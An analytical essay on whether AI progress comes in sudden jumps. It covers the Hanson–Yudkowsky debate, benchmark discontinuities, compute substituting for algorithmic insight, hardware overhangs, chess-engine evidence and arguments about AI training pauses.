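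In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky argued that if ability depends on a large stock of accumulated knowledge, as Hanson holds, AlphaGo Zero shouldn't have played better than programs that used the centuries of human Go theory it discarded. A single laboratory with a fairly simple design also shouldn't have moved so far ahead. In about two years, computers went from never having come close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human.

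Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was another general tool, like linear regression, which also beats people at particular tasks. He expected AI that could do most jobs to need complicated combinations of many tools. He also argued that one big advance is weak evidence of how often big advances occur, just as one large earthquake shouldn't much change estimates of how common they are, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

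Whether he is right about this depends on how Yudkowsky chose the example. Suppose, for illustration, that advances as large as AlphaGo Zero come at random, on average once in ten years if Hanson is right and once in two years if Yudkowsky is. The chance of at least one in a given year is then about 10% on Hanson's view and 39% on Yudkowsky's. If they had agreed beforehand to watch that year, one such advance would favour Yudkowsky by about four to one, and another the next year would raise that to seventeen to one. But Yudkowsky chose AlphaGo Zero after the fact because it was striking. Over a decade, the chance of at least one such advance is 63% on Hanson's view and 99% on Yudkowsky's, so finding one favours Yudkowsky by less than two to one.

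Yudkowsky asked what would change Hanson's mind, short of the world ending. In 2018 Hanson proposed a test based on citations. If machine learning had become unusually lumpy, even if only in the previous five years, citations should be unusually unequal among its recent papers. He predicted that they would be distributed much as in other fields.

Nobody appears to have published the results of such a test. *The skewness of computer science* (2009) covers a related subject but predates the deep-learning boom. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) covers the design of computer systems, not machine learning. Of the roughly 2,100 papers it examines, only seven had more than 1,000 citations after five years, and one of those had 5,229.

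Even a completed test might not settle the question, because citations could depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. Suppose two fields have a thousand papers each, and the best paper is worth ten times as much as a typical one in the first field and ten thousand times as much in the second. If researchers in both fields cite the best paper most, the second best a little less, and so on, citations will be distributed the same way in both fields.

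Hanson raised this possibility but thought it unlikely, and wanted clear evidence that fields differ in lumpiness. Yet citations would look nearly uniform across fields either if all fields were equally lumpy or if citations were a poor measure of lumpiness. Hanson conceded in the interview that lumpiness might vary between fields "in some more fundamental sense". He had earlier suggested patents as a more direct source of evidence, because economists can compare their values as well as their citations.

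### How the choice of measure changes the answer

The first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, was a discontinuity in the time needed to send a 140-character message, equal to 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate. But it took 16 hours to transmit 98 words. Grace calculates that a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words, so the cable did not speed up the sending of long reports.

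Recent AI results depend on the measure in the same way. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), as revised in April, gives the best score at the test's release in March 2026 as 0.50%. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the model a "step-function change" in the abilities of leading AI systems, though the foundation doesn't claim that it is AGI.

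Part of the leap comes from how ARC Prize calculates the score. For each level an AI completes, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a human needs by the number the AI used, and squares the result. An AI that completed every level would score about 0.5% if it used 14 times as many actions as the human baseline, and about 63% if it used 1.26 times as many. An 11-fold gain in efficiency would therefore raise the score 125-fold. This accounts for only some of the increase, because actual scores also reflect levels the AI never completed.

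In July, ARC Prize had also measured an intermediate score of 30.16%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. If scores had kept rising at their average rate from March to July, they would have reached 62.7% four or five months later. Astra reached it in about six weeks, which is a discontinuity of roughly three months by AI Impacts' method. Two earlier results are a very weak basis for a trend, but they are enough to show that a large rise on a new test can be a small discontinuity when measured in years.

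Astra's score also depended on the harness, the program that connects the model to the games. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, Astra scored 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats 62.7% as the jump that the benchmark supports. The remaining 37 points came from running the same model with a better harness.

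Broader measures changed much less. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI. Astra's score of 167 is only about two months ahead of that pace. On Artificial Analysis's combined index (2026), Astra scored six points more than its predecessor and tied for first place with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) found roughly steady exponential growth over a longer period in many measures of AI, including patents, publications and benchmarks.

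Combining many tests hides jumps in any one of them. In a simple average of 40 tests, a 62-point rise on one would raise the average by only about 1.6 points. AI Impacts found a similar pattern in older technologies. Individual product features, such as ship size, had 4.6 discontinuities per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures.

A smooth index is therefore good evidence about AI's average progress but poor evidence about any particular ability. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Before the test's release, ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing humans from AI.

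## How compute growth smooths progress when it can replace insight

If compute can make up for a missing idea, developers can reach the same capability somewhat later by training on more chips. The delay depends on how much compute the idea would save and how fast compute grows.

### What an insight is worth in months

Suppose that a model's capability depends only on its effective compute, *A* × *T*. Logarithms turn this product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute into a sum:

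$$\log(\text{effective compute}) = \log A + \log T$$

An insight adds to the first term, and growth in compute adds to the second. If training compute grows 4.1 times a year, an insight with a compute-equivalent gain of *g* therefore does as much for capability as this many years of compute growth:

$$\frac{\log g}{\log 4.1}$$

A twofold gain equals about 6 months of compute growth, a threefold gain about 9 months and a tenfold gain about 1.6 years. A thousandfold gain equals only 4.9 years. If compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI now estimates, a tenfold gain equals about 1.4 years.

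The Transformer was one of the largest insights in the field. In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, or about 17 months of compute growth, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7 (10 months to 2.7 years). For English-to-French translation, Hernandez and Brown found that the Transformer had a gain of 61 over a 2014 design, or 2.9 years. Smaller techniques can also help a lot on particular tasks. According to *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a single improvement in prompting, fine-tuning or scaffolding (the software around a model) often helps more in some domain than 5 times as much training compute (14 months of growth), and sometimes more than 20 times as much (2.1 years).

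These figures compare an insight with compute growth alone. The usual trend already includes some new ideas, so the figures overstate how far an insight lifts capability above it. If algorithms normally improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 12.3-fold a year, and an extra tenfold gain puts a developer only about 11 months ahead.

The conversion assumes that extra compute helps every algorithm equally. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tested this using the research organisation METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models in the same family use the same algorithms. Doubling training compute lengthened the time horizon by about 37%, and a single slope fitted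 both families well over roughly four orders of magnitude of compute. This is fairly direct evidence that compute can raise capability without new ideas, though it comes from only two families, and the gains levelled off slightly among the largest models.

### Droughts, rivals and small gains

If algorithms normally improve threefold a year and researchers go a year without a new idea, effective compute still grows 4.1-fold instead of 12.3-fold. On a log scale that is 56% of the usual pace, so progress slows but doesn't stop. Ho and colleagues estimate that between 2014 and 2023 training compute grew about a millionfold, while better algorithms had the same effect as a further 22,000-fold increase in compute. By that estimate, compute supplied a similar share of past growth, about 58%.

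This assumes that developers keep buying chips when ideas run out. It also assumes that the lack of ideas has nothing to do with compute, which may be wrong. More compute can make up for bad luck in research, but a shortage of compute could slow both sources of progress at once. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use for their forecasts, algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, so if compute growth halves, algorithmic progress eventually slows by half too. They applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the present trend continued.

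Compute growth can also limit how far one developer gets ahead. If a developer finds a tenfold improvement and keeps it secret, a rival with the old algorithm can build an equally good model with ten times the training compute. Normal growth would give the rival that much compute in 1.6 years, but the leader's compute would grow too, so the rival would still be 1.6 years behind. To catch up, the rival has to outspend the leader, copy the idea or find another one. Outspending is realistic for a twofold or threefold gain if the rival has the money and can get the chips, but much less so for a hundredfold gain when the leader already spends billions of dollars a year on compute.

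Small ideas smooth progress because their timing averages out. Suppose about 100 equally large ideas arrive at random in an average year and together produce the usual threefold gain. The number in any one year will typically differ from 100 by about 10, its square root. Algorithmic progress then varies by about a tenth from year to year, and total progress by less than a twentieth, because compute supplies more than half of the total.

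If a single idea supplied the average year's gain from ideas instead, more than a third of years would have no new idea. Compute growth would still keep progress at 56% of its usual pace in those years, and progress would reach 144% in a year with two ideas. Averaging smooths progress less if ideas differ greatly in size, since one very large idea can outweigh a hundred small ones. It also fails if the small ideas have no effect until the whole set is complete, as with the nuclear bomb.

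### How fast algorithms improve

How well compute can make up for a shortage of new insights depends on how much of normal progress comes from algorithms. Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. Their estimate is based on models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns to predict text.

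Whitfill and colleagues used the slope from their two model families to work out how much growth in effective compute was implied by the growth of METR's time horizon, then subtracted the actual growth in training compute. The remainder was about 3.5-fold a year. This estimate includes some gains from post-training, in which developers teach a pre-trained model to follow instructions or reason at length. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made a similar calculation with a score that combines 38 benchmarks and got about 6-fold. In his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gave a personal best guess of 10-fold, counting both pre-training and post-training.

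The last column of the table shows how fast progress would continue if new ideas stopped but training compute kept growing 4.1-fold a year. It gives this speed as a share of the normal pace, both measured on a log scale.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range | What it covers | Pace without new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 3 | 1.5 to 64 (later revision) | text prediction, pre-training only | 56% |
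| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5 | 1.9 to 37 | length of tasks, some post-training | 53% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1 to 50 | many benchmarks, mostly pre-training | 44% |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 | 2 to 50 | all training, a personal judgement | 38% |

Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Post-training has become much more important since 2023, so an estimate that leaves it out should be lower. Algorithms may also have improved faster recently. Benchmarks can raise an estimate, because developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them, which makes progress look faster than it is in practical use.

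A larger problem is separating the effects of algorithms and compute. The more steeply scores rise with compute, the less of the improvement comes from algorithms. In the *Rosetta Stone* paper, Ho and colleagues measured this slope in three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. The slope for LLaMA 2 implies that algorithms improve about 4-fold a year, while the much shallower slope for LLaMA 3.1 implies about 20-fold. Cunningham and colleagues use a steeper slope of 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each tenfold increase in compute. If that slope reflects compute alone, compute growth accounts for about 9 of the 14 points by which scores rise each year, and algorithms improve only about twofold a year.

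The 2024 study also assumed that every developer's algorithms were equally good at any given time. Ho accepts that this is false, and reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that algorithms might have improved at as little as a ninth of the rate the study found. Comparing OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 partly avoids these problems. The two models took about the same amount of compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which suggests a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. The evidence fits a gain of several times a year, but it isn't enough to tell whether compute supplies most of today's progress or well under half.

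### Christiano's argument for continuity

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) gave a reason besides compute growth to expect smooth progress. He argued that it is easier to work out how to do a slightly worse version of something than to do the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of AGI before anyone builds AGI itself. He added that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world, so AI's effects should arrive gradually too.

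The same reasoning applies to a single insight. A tenfold improvement might arrive in five stages, each a gain of about 1.6 times, equivalent to four months of compute growth. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, followed this pattern to some extent. Before developers trained models to do this, users got better answers by asking ordinary models to think step by step.

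Christiano's argument is strongest where many people are competing to achieve something valuable, because they have a reason to find and use inferior versions of it. It is weaker for an idea that nobody is looking for. His second step also needs a separate defence, since a system with most of its successor's ideas may have far less effect than its successor. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky objects that progress may look gradual in retrospect, once people know what to plot, even if it did not look gradual at the time.

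Critics can also accept that the worse version comes first and still expect a sharp change. Suppose the established method improves twofold a year, while a new method starts a quarter as good but improves eightfold a year. The new method catches up after one year. From then on, the best available performance grows eightfold a year instead of twofold, although it doesn't jump when the new method takes over. Three years after that point, it is 64 times as high as it would have been on the old trend.

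Forecasters in this example have a year's warning only if they measure how fast the inferior method is improving, rather than looking only at the best system available. The change could be even sharper if few people work on the new method until it catches up, because money and researchers would then move to it all at once. Christiano's argument is therefore much better evidence against sudden jumps in capability than against sudden changes in how fast capability grows.

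### The record since 2023

The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a partial test, because it covers a period in which compute grew quickly and a new kind of model appeared. It uses the method of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, in which Ho and colleagues assume that a model's benchmark score depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. They estimate both from 1,324 scores by 179 models. The calculation uses no release dates or training compute, so it does not force progress to look steady.

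On the paper's scale, which differs from that of the published index, GPT-4 scored 1.60 in March 2023, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 in June 2024, and GPT-5 2.65 in August 2025. The best-fitting trend with one change in growth rate places it in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, or 1.95 times the earlier rate. The published index has followed a nearly straight line since September 2024.

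Reasoning models are the obvious explanation for the faster growth, since every model that set a new record in the paper's data after October 2024 was one. But the estimated change came several months before they became common, so either the date is slightly wrong or something else contributed. It is also uncertain whether growth sped up at all, because the paper's method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average when tested on artificial data that had none. METR's time horizon gives some support for an acceleration, since its doubling time may have shortened from seven months to four during 2024.

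According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models had a compute-equivalent gain of roughly 10 on tests of graduate-level science and competition mathematics. On the scale of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, a tenfold gain is worth about 0.39 units. By August 2025, the faster growth since April 2024 had added about 0.45 units more than the old pace would have, so a single tenfold gain could explain most of the difference. But if growth continued at the faster pace until September 2026, the excess reached about 0.8 units, equivalent to a gain of more than 100-fold. One idea with a fixed tenfold gain can't explain that. Either the reasoning method kept improving as developers put more work and compute into it, or other sources of progress also sped up. In the first case, reasoning models would be an example of a new method that speeds up progress without causing a large jump.

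The lead a developer gains from such a change has been short. When the paper appeared, the ten best models, which included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months of progress. Substituting compute for insight could explain these small gaps, since 0.2 units correspond to only about 3.3 times as much training compute. Developers copying one another, or several having the same ideas at about the same time, could also explain them.

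### Why a steady index can't show substitution

Suppose algorithmic efficiency and training compute both grow fourfold a year. If capability is proportional to their product, it grows 16-fold a year. If they are perfect complements, so that capability is proportional to whichever is smaller, it grows fourfold. Both cases produce a straight line on a log scale, so steady growth in a capability index is compatible with either.

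To tell whether compute and insight are substitutes or complements, we would need a period in which one grew without the other, and such periods are rare. Ho and colleagues note that developers have generally introduced better algorithms and larger training runs together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In his 2026 essay, Ho observes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. That suggests better algorithms and data can make up for a lack of compute growth. Testing whether compute growth can make up for a lack of new ideas would require a period with few new ideas.

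The closest historical cases are the "AI winters" of 1974–1980 and 1987–2000, when researchers got stuck and funding fell. Douglas and Verstyuk calculated long-run growth from computing resources and the number of researchers, and found that neither winter stands out from it. But most of their data from those years are counts of papers and patents, which researchers can keep producing even when AI systems aren't improving. Their series also has only one observation per decade before 2000, so the first winter could have begun and ended between two data points.

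The index averages many tests, so it would also barely be affected if models kept failing the few that measure an ability no amount of compute could produce without a new idea. Comparisons within a model family are better evidence of substitution because the algorithm stays the same while compute grows, but they too cover only tasks that the existing algorithm can learn.

### When compute itself arrives in lumps

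Compute grows 4.1 times a year on average across the field, but no developer's compute grows that evenly. A developer that trains a new flagship model every two years needs almost 17 times as much compute each time to keep up with the average. If it opens a data centre with ten times the capacity of its last one, it gains 1.6 years of average compute growth at once, as much as it would gain from an insight equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. The best model in the world improves more smoothly than any one developer's models, provided developers expand at different times.

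Compute doesn't always grow smoothly. Douglas and Verstyuk quote research on training compute which found that a new group of large models appeared in late 2015, 100 to 1,000 times above the earlier trend. At a growth rate of 4.1 times a year, that gap equals 3.3 to 4.9 years of growth. Ho and colleagues describe another sharp rise in the compute used for language models around 2018 and 2019, after which growth returned to roughly its earlier rate. If compute substitutes well for insight, a sudden increase in spending can therefore cause a sudden advance even without a new idea.

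## How compute growth enlarges jumps when an insight is missing

Compute growth can make up for a missing idea only if the old algorithm could eventually reach the capability. If it never could, more chips do nothing for that capability until somebody finds the idea. Developers keep adding chips in the meantime, so the jump can be bigger if the idea takes longer to find.

### Capability as the smaller of two inputs

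In the extreme case, compute and insight are perfect complements, and capability is the smaller of two quantities:

$$C = \min(A, T)$$

*T* is training compute. *A* here means the most training compute that existing algorithms can use effectively, rather than their efficiency. Both start at 1.

Suppose that compute is the scarce input, and researchers find an idea that raises *A* to 100 overnight. Capability stays at 1 at first, because developers don't have enough chips for more. If compute grows by a factor of 4.1 each year, capability reaches 4.1 after one year, about 17 after two, and 100 after 3.3 years, when the idea has its full effect.

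Now suppose that insight is the scarce input. *A* stays at 1 for five years while training compute grows about 1,160-fold, and capability doesn't change. If somebody then finds an idea that lets developers use all of this compute, capability rises about 1,160-fold as soon as they train a model with it. A hardware overhang is compute like this, which already exists or is affordable but can't yield a capability until someone finds the missing insight.

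The overhang only sets an upper limit on the jump. If the new idea raises *A* to 100, capability rises 100-fold, and the rest of the compute adds nothing until another idea raises *A* further. If *A* rises in many small steps, so does capability, however large the overhang. A big jump therefore needs both a big overhang and either one big insight or a set of small ones that have no effect until the set is complete.

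The overhang also depends on whether developers keep spending more on chips. Training compute has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year partly because chips have improved and partly because developers have bought more of them and run them for longer. If AI budgets stayed flat during the search and the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two years, developers would have only about 6 times as much compute after five years. After ten years they would have 32 times as much, compared with 1.3 million times as much if compute kept growing at its current rate.

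Whether such a jump counts as a discontinuity depends on which period a forecaster extrapolates from. The 1,160-fold rise only returns capability to where it would have been if the idea had come on time, so it lies on the trend from before the stall. It is enormous compared with the five flat years, which are the more relevant comparison for anyone who has to prepare for the new capability.

### Shulman and Sandberg's argument

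Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, applied this reasoning to human-level AI. They started from several AI researchers' argument that human-level AI will probably exist before 2060, because computers will cheaply exceed the human brain's processing power within a few decades and programmers will then need at most another two decades to write the software. Critics usually attack the step from hardware to software, because people could have fast enough computers without knowing how to program them.

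Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow if the critics were right. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarises their case, which has four premises:

1. Better hardware gives only a weak push to software. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and about 20 times as many people worked in computer science, without an equally radical improvement in AI.
2. The key insights come one after another. Researchers can't start the next experiment until they have the results of the last, so 10,000 people working for a year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten.
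3. Hardware keeps improving while researchers search.
4. An AI's effective intelligence grows with the hardware it runs on, which can make it faster, cleverer or more numerous.

If the software for human-level AI is easy to write, developers will build the AI as soon as they can afford to run one copy. They will have little hardware left for extra copies, and the AI's total power will at first grow only as fast as hardware does. If the software is hard to write, hardware will have improved far beyond what one copy needs by the time the AI is built. For example, suppose that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, and that the AI arrives 20 years after developers could first afford to run one copy. On the first day, they could run about 1,000 copies for what one would have cost 20 years earlier.

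Human-level AI should therefore take off slowly if it arrives early and sharply if it arrives late. Sandberg added that it looks hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth transition. He thought a sharp transition would be dangerous because few societies would have prepared for it and developers would have strong reasons to compromise on safety to be first.

But the minimum formula allows a late, smooth transition. *A* can rise in small steps while *T* is far above it. Decades of small insights would then produce human-level AI late, when hardware is abundant, with each version only slightly better than the last. A transition could also be late and smooth if hardware stopped improving during the search. To rule out the case of many small steps, Shulman and Sandberg need a further assumption, either that the last insight is large or that AI slightly below human level is far less useful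 than human-level AI. The second assumption is plausible for some kinds of work. If AI researchers need constant supervision, the number of human supervisors limits how many are worth running. If they need no supervision, the only limit is the number of chips.

### Whether unused compute accumulates

Compute can accumulate even when nobody is buying it for AI. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes the reserve that existed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and chip factories could easily switch to new designs. The essay puts the growth of the world's AI computing capacity since the start of 2022 at 1,000-fold, but the seven-month doubling time it also gives implies only about 170-fold. Even 170-fold growth is far more than better chips alone could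 have supplied in four years.

AI developers have since used up much of this reserve. By the second quarter of 2026, demand for AI computing was growing faster than supply, and rental prices for four-year-old H100 chips had begun to rise. Second Thoughts cites an analyst's forecast that AI will take most of the world's memory chip output in 2026 and 69% in 2027. Once AI is the main customer, it can't keep growing by taking chips from other industries. A general stall in AI would now also cut the orders that pay for new factories, so compute would grow much more slowly than 4.1 times a year.

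However, a missing insight needn't stall AI in general. A developer whose models can't go on learning after training can still sell chatbots and coding assistants, so it has good reason to keep buying chips. Those chips would all be in use, but the developer could move them to a new use if it were valuable enough. The overhang is therefore more likely to grow rapidly when the missing insight blocks one ability than when it blocks all further progress.

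Developers could move a lot of compute this way, because their largest training runs use only a fraction of it. If OpenAI had put everything it spent on compute in 2024 into the final runs of its released models, it would have had almost 14 times as much compute for them, equal to about 1.9 years of normal growth. But it would have had to stop its experiments and cut off its customers, so the amount it could realistically have moved is smaller.

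Developers may soon draw on that reserve without any breakthrough. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, they may be able to keep expanding training runs fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their compute, even as the total grows more slowly. The article also argues that investors buy fewer chips than they could because they are uncertain about returns. A striking new result might reduce this uncertainty, and investors could then add to the overhang just when the insight arrives.

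These limits apply if the missing idea needs as much compute as today's largest runs. If it needs a thousandth as much, the overhang is already a thousandfold, even though every chip is in use. Nobody can measure how much compute an unknown algorithm would need, but people can check how early a known algorithm would have worked.

### Modern chess programs on old computers

*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) tested how well Stockfish 8, a 2016 chess program, would have played on older computers. The study simulated slower machines by limiting how many positions the program could examine, and estimated the program's strength on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. Stockfish would have matched world champion Garry Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 on an ordinary PC processor from 1994, three years before IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat him.

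Hippke had inferred the old machines' speeds from general processor ratings. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) instead used measurements of Stockfish on old processors, which moved the date from 1994 to 1997. PC programs of the time didn't reach the same level until around 2006, so the overhang was still about ten years at its largest. He had originally estimated the overhang in compute as a factor of 100 to 1,000, or 3.3 to 4.9 years of growth at today's pace.

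Hippke also ran the test the other way round. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) compares Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The old version needed about 32 times as much compute to play as well as the new one, while good home processors had become only about 8 times faster. He attributes 50–70% of the improvement to better algorithms and the rest to hardware, although he tested only fast games.

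The old program could catch up with more compute, so chess over this range doesn't fit the minimum formula. But the returns diminish steeply. In the recheck, halving Stockfish 8's compute lowered its rating by 14 Elo points at the fastest setting and 335 at the slowest. An old program already running on a fast machine gains little from a faster one, and may need enormously more compute to match the gain from a good idea.

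Chess ratings rose smoothly, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, even though hardware was far ahead of the algorithms for part of that time. Programmers found improvements one at a time, and each used up a little of the hardware overhang. If somebody had brought Stockfish 8 back to 1997, ratings would have jumped by about nine years' worth of progress.

### Whether insights depend on hardware

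An overhang also requires that the missing idea would have worked on earlier machines. If new algorithms are mostly adaptations to the hardware of their day, they would have helped little a decade earlier. In 2021 Christiano offered prizes for experiments on this question in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*

Hippke found that Stockfish 8 kept a large advantage on the PCs of the late 1990s, but a smaller one on the much slower machines of the 1980s. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach 3,000 points on an old Pentium. Older computers don't have enough memory to run some networks at all. Hippke notes that if human-level AI depends on a new kind of chip, the vast stock of older chips may be useless to it, and the overhang will be smaller until factories have made enough of the new ones.

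Researchers may also need new hardware to find an idea that would have run on old hardware. Stockfish's developers play thousands of fast games to test each change to the program, according to the discussion under Hippke's recheck. A programmer in 1997 could have run the finished program but didn't have enough computing power for all the tests used to develop it. Programmers at the time therefore couldn't have exploited all of the ten-year overhang we see in hindsight.

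AI developers also rely on experiments. If growing compute lets them test more ideas, they are less likely to go long without the missing insight while compute is growing quickly, and they should find it before a very large overhang builds up. The serial work Sandberg describes limits this effect, because some experiments must wait for the results of others however many chips there are.

The premise that better hardware does little to advance software has held up poorly in at least one field, language models. Ho and colleagues estimate that compute growth supplied more than half of the progress there during the deep-learning boom, which came after Shulman and Sandberg wrote. If the same methods lead to human-level AI, developers will reach it near the limit of the compute they can afford, which is Shulman and Sandberg's early case. If human-level AI requires an ability that depends on an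 insight scaling can't replace, their late case still applies to that ability.

### Running many copies of a trained model

Even a training run that uses every chip a developer can afford leaves an overhang, because the developer can then use those chips to run the model. In a comment on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a reader guesses that GPT-4 was trained on about 10,000 chips and can run on about 8. If so, the training chips could run about 1,250 copies.

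The ratio is only a guess, but there is reason to expect it to grow. The same reader points out that a model three times as large takes about nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run. The compute needed to run a copy therefore rises with the square root of training compute. If training compute and the number of chips in the cluster both grow 4.1-fold in a year, each copy needs about twice as much compute, and the cluster can run about twice as many copies.

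Shulman and Sandberg's conclusion that change would be more gradual if human-level AI arrived early is weaker under present methods. They assumed that a project at the limit of its budget would have little computing power left to run more copies. That would be true if running the first human-level AI took most of the project's computing power, but training now takes far more than running a copy does, so the project could run thousands of copies even if the AI arrived early.

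AI Impacts' reply about copying applies here too, because the new copies would mostly replace slightly worse ones. The shortage of compute in 2026 supports this reply. Software engineers often run many AI agents at once, and according to Second Thoughts they can easily use more AI output in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year. The chips that would run a new model are already running its predecessor, so the gain is the difference between the two models.

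The reply fails if the predecessor couldn't do the job at all. Suppose one model can carry out research projects without supervision and the previous one couldn't. The developer could then add thousands of unsupervised researchers soon after training ends, although how much they could discover with a fixed stock of chips is a separate question.

### Precedents in other technologies

Jeffrey Heninger's *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023) concludes that there are none. Heninger looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where something external, such as a war or a law, had halted a technology while an important input to it kept improving, and where progress then caught up quickly.

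The closest case he found was the land speed record. It stopped rising in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, and didn't rise significantly again until 1963. During the gap, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers put jet engines in cars, the record rose very fast for two years, though it didn't quite return to its earlier trend and then stalled again. Few people spent much money on the record, and with more at stake somebody might have built a jet car sooner.

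Other candidates were weaker. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that better production methods had accumulated during the ban. The US navy showed a somewhat similar pattern between the world wars, but according to a follow-up comment on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, the navies of the other great powers did not, and international politics mostly determines how many ships a country builds.

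Heninger set aside technologies that had stalled for internal technical reasons, because he wanted to know what would happen after a government pause. These cases are more relevant to a missing insight. Optical cables improved steadily through three generations, and most steps between generations needed a single significant change. The step to the fourth generation needed three changes to work at the same time. It came late, and the cables then improved fast enough to return to the old trend. Progress in particle accelerators also slowed as existing designs reached their limits and sped up when physicists invented new ones.

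These examples show that a technology can stall for lack of an idea and then grow rapidly once someone finds it. They are weaker evidence for an overhang, because the new designs may have caused the rapid growth without any accumulated input. A reader of AI Impacts also questioned how far the survey applies to AI. In many technologies the bottleneck is research on the technology itself, whereas in AI it may be compute, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not frontier AI advances.

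### Pauses in AI training

Even when no insight is missing, a government could create an overhang by forbidding developers to use compute they can afford.

*AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023) argues that this makes a pause dangerous. Most pause proposals would stop large training runs but not the development of better chips. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021, and at that rate it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause. When the pause ended, developers could immediately train much more powerful models, and researchers would have little time to test each new level of capability before the next arrived.

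Over a ten-year pause, better chips alone would allow a sixteenfold jump in training compute, which equals only two years of normal growth. The jump would be larger if other inputs also kept improving.

The main dispute is over how much larger the jumps would be. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an August 2023 essay, argues that a pause would reduce demand for nearly every input to AI progress. Companies would invest less in chips and research, and fewer people would enter the field. Some of these inputs also depend on one another, so developers couldn't catch up on all of them at once.

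A commenter on the essay reached the opposite conclusion. He calculated that after a three-year pause the largest run would be about 32,000 times larger in effective terms, with a factor of 64 from new chips, 64 from better algorithms and 8 from higher spending. But on Belrose's trend, chips improve only about 2.3-fold in three years. If algorithms improved threefold a year, they would add a factor of 27, and with the same rise in spending the total would be about 500. That jump would still equal about two and a half years of normal progress. With better chips alone, it would equal about four months.

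The size of the jump therefore depends mostly on what the pause covers. A cap on the largest training runs would let research on algorithms continue, and sales of existing models would keep up demand for chips. Another commenter thinks about 90% of the overhang problem would remain in that case. A ban that also stopped the research would leave much less to catch up on.

Developers might also be unable to use all the extra compute immediately. AI Impacts describes two simple possibilities, in which progress could either return to where it would have been without the pause or resume at its old rate from where it stopped. The actual outcome would probably fall between the two, partly because developers learn from each run how to manage a larger one. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the developer had completed one of 10²⁷ FLOP the year before.

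Belrose's argument also requires the pause to end suddenly. A commenter on Belrose's essay objected that nobody was proposing to stop temporarily and then remove all limits. Belrose expected politics to make the end of a pause rapid or haphazard, whatever its designers intended. AI Impacts considers a complete reversal unlikely because governments find it easier to impose rules than to repeal them. When scientists ended their temporary ban on recombinant DNA experiments in 1975, for example, they replaced it with strict guidelines.

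Even if a pause creates a real overhang, it may still do more good than harm, because it provides time and the rebound has to be very fast to cancel that benefit. Suppose that without a pause, researchers would have two years to work with increasingly powerful models before the most dangerous ones appeared. Researchers would lose none of that time if developers took two years to catch up after a pause, but would lose most of it if catching up took only three months.

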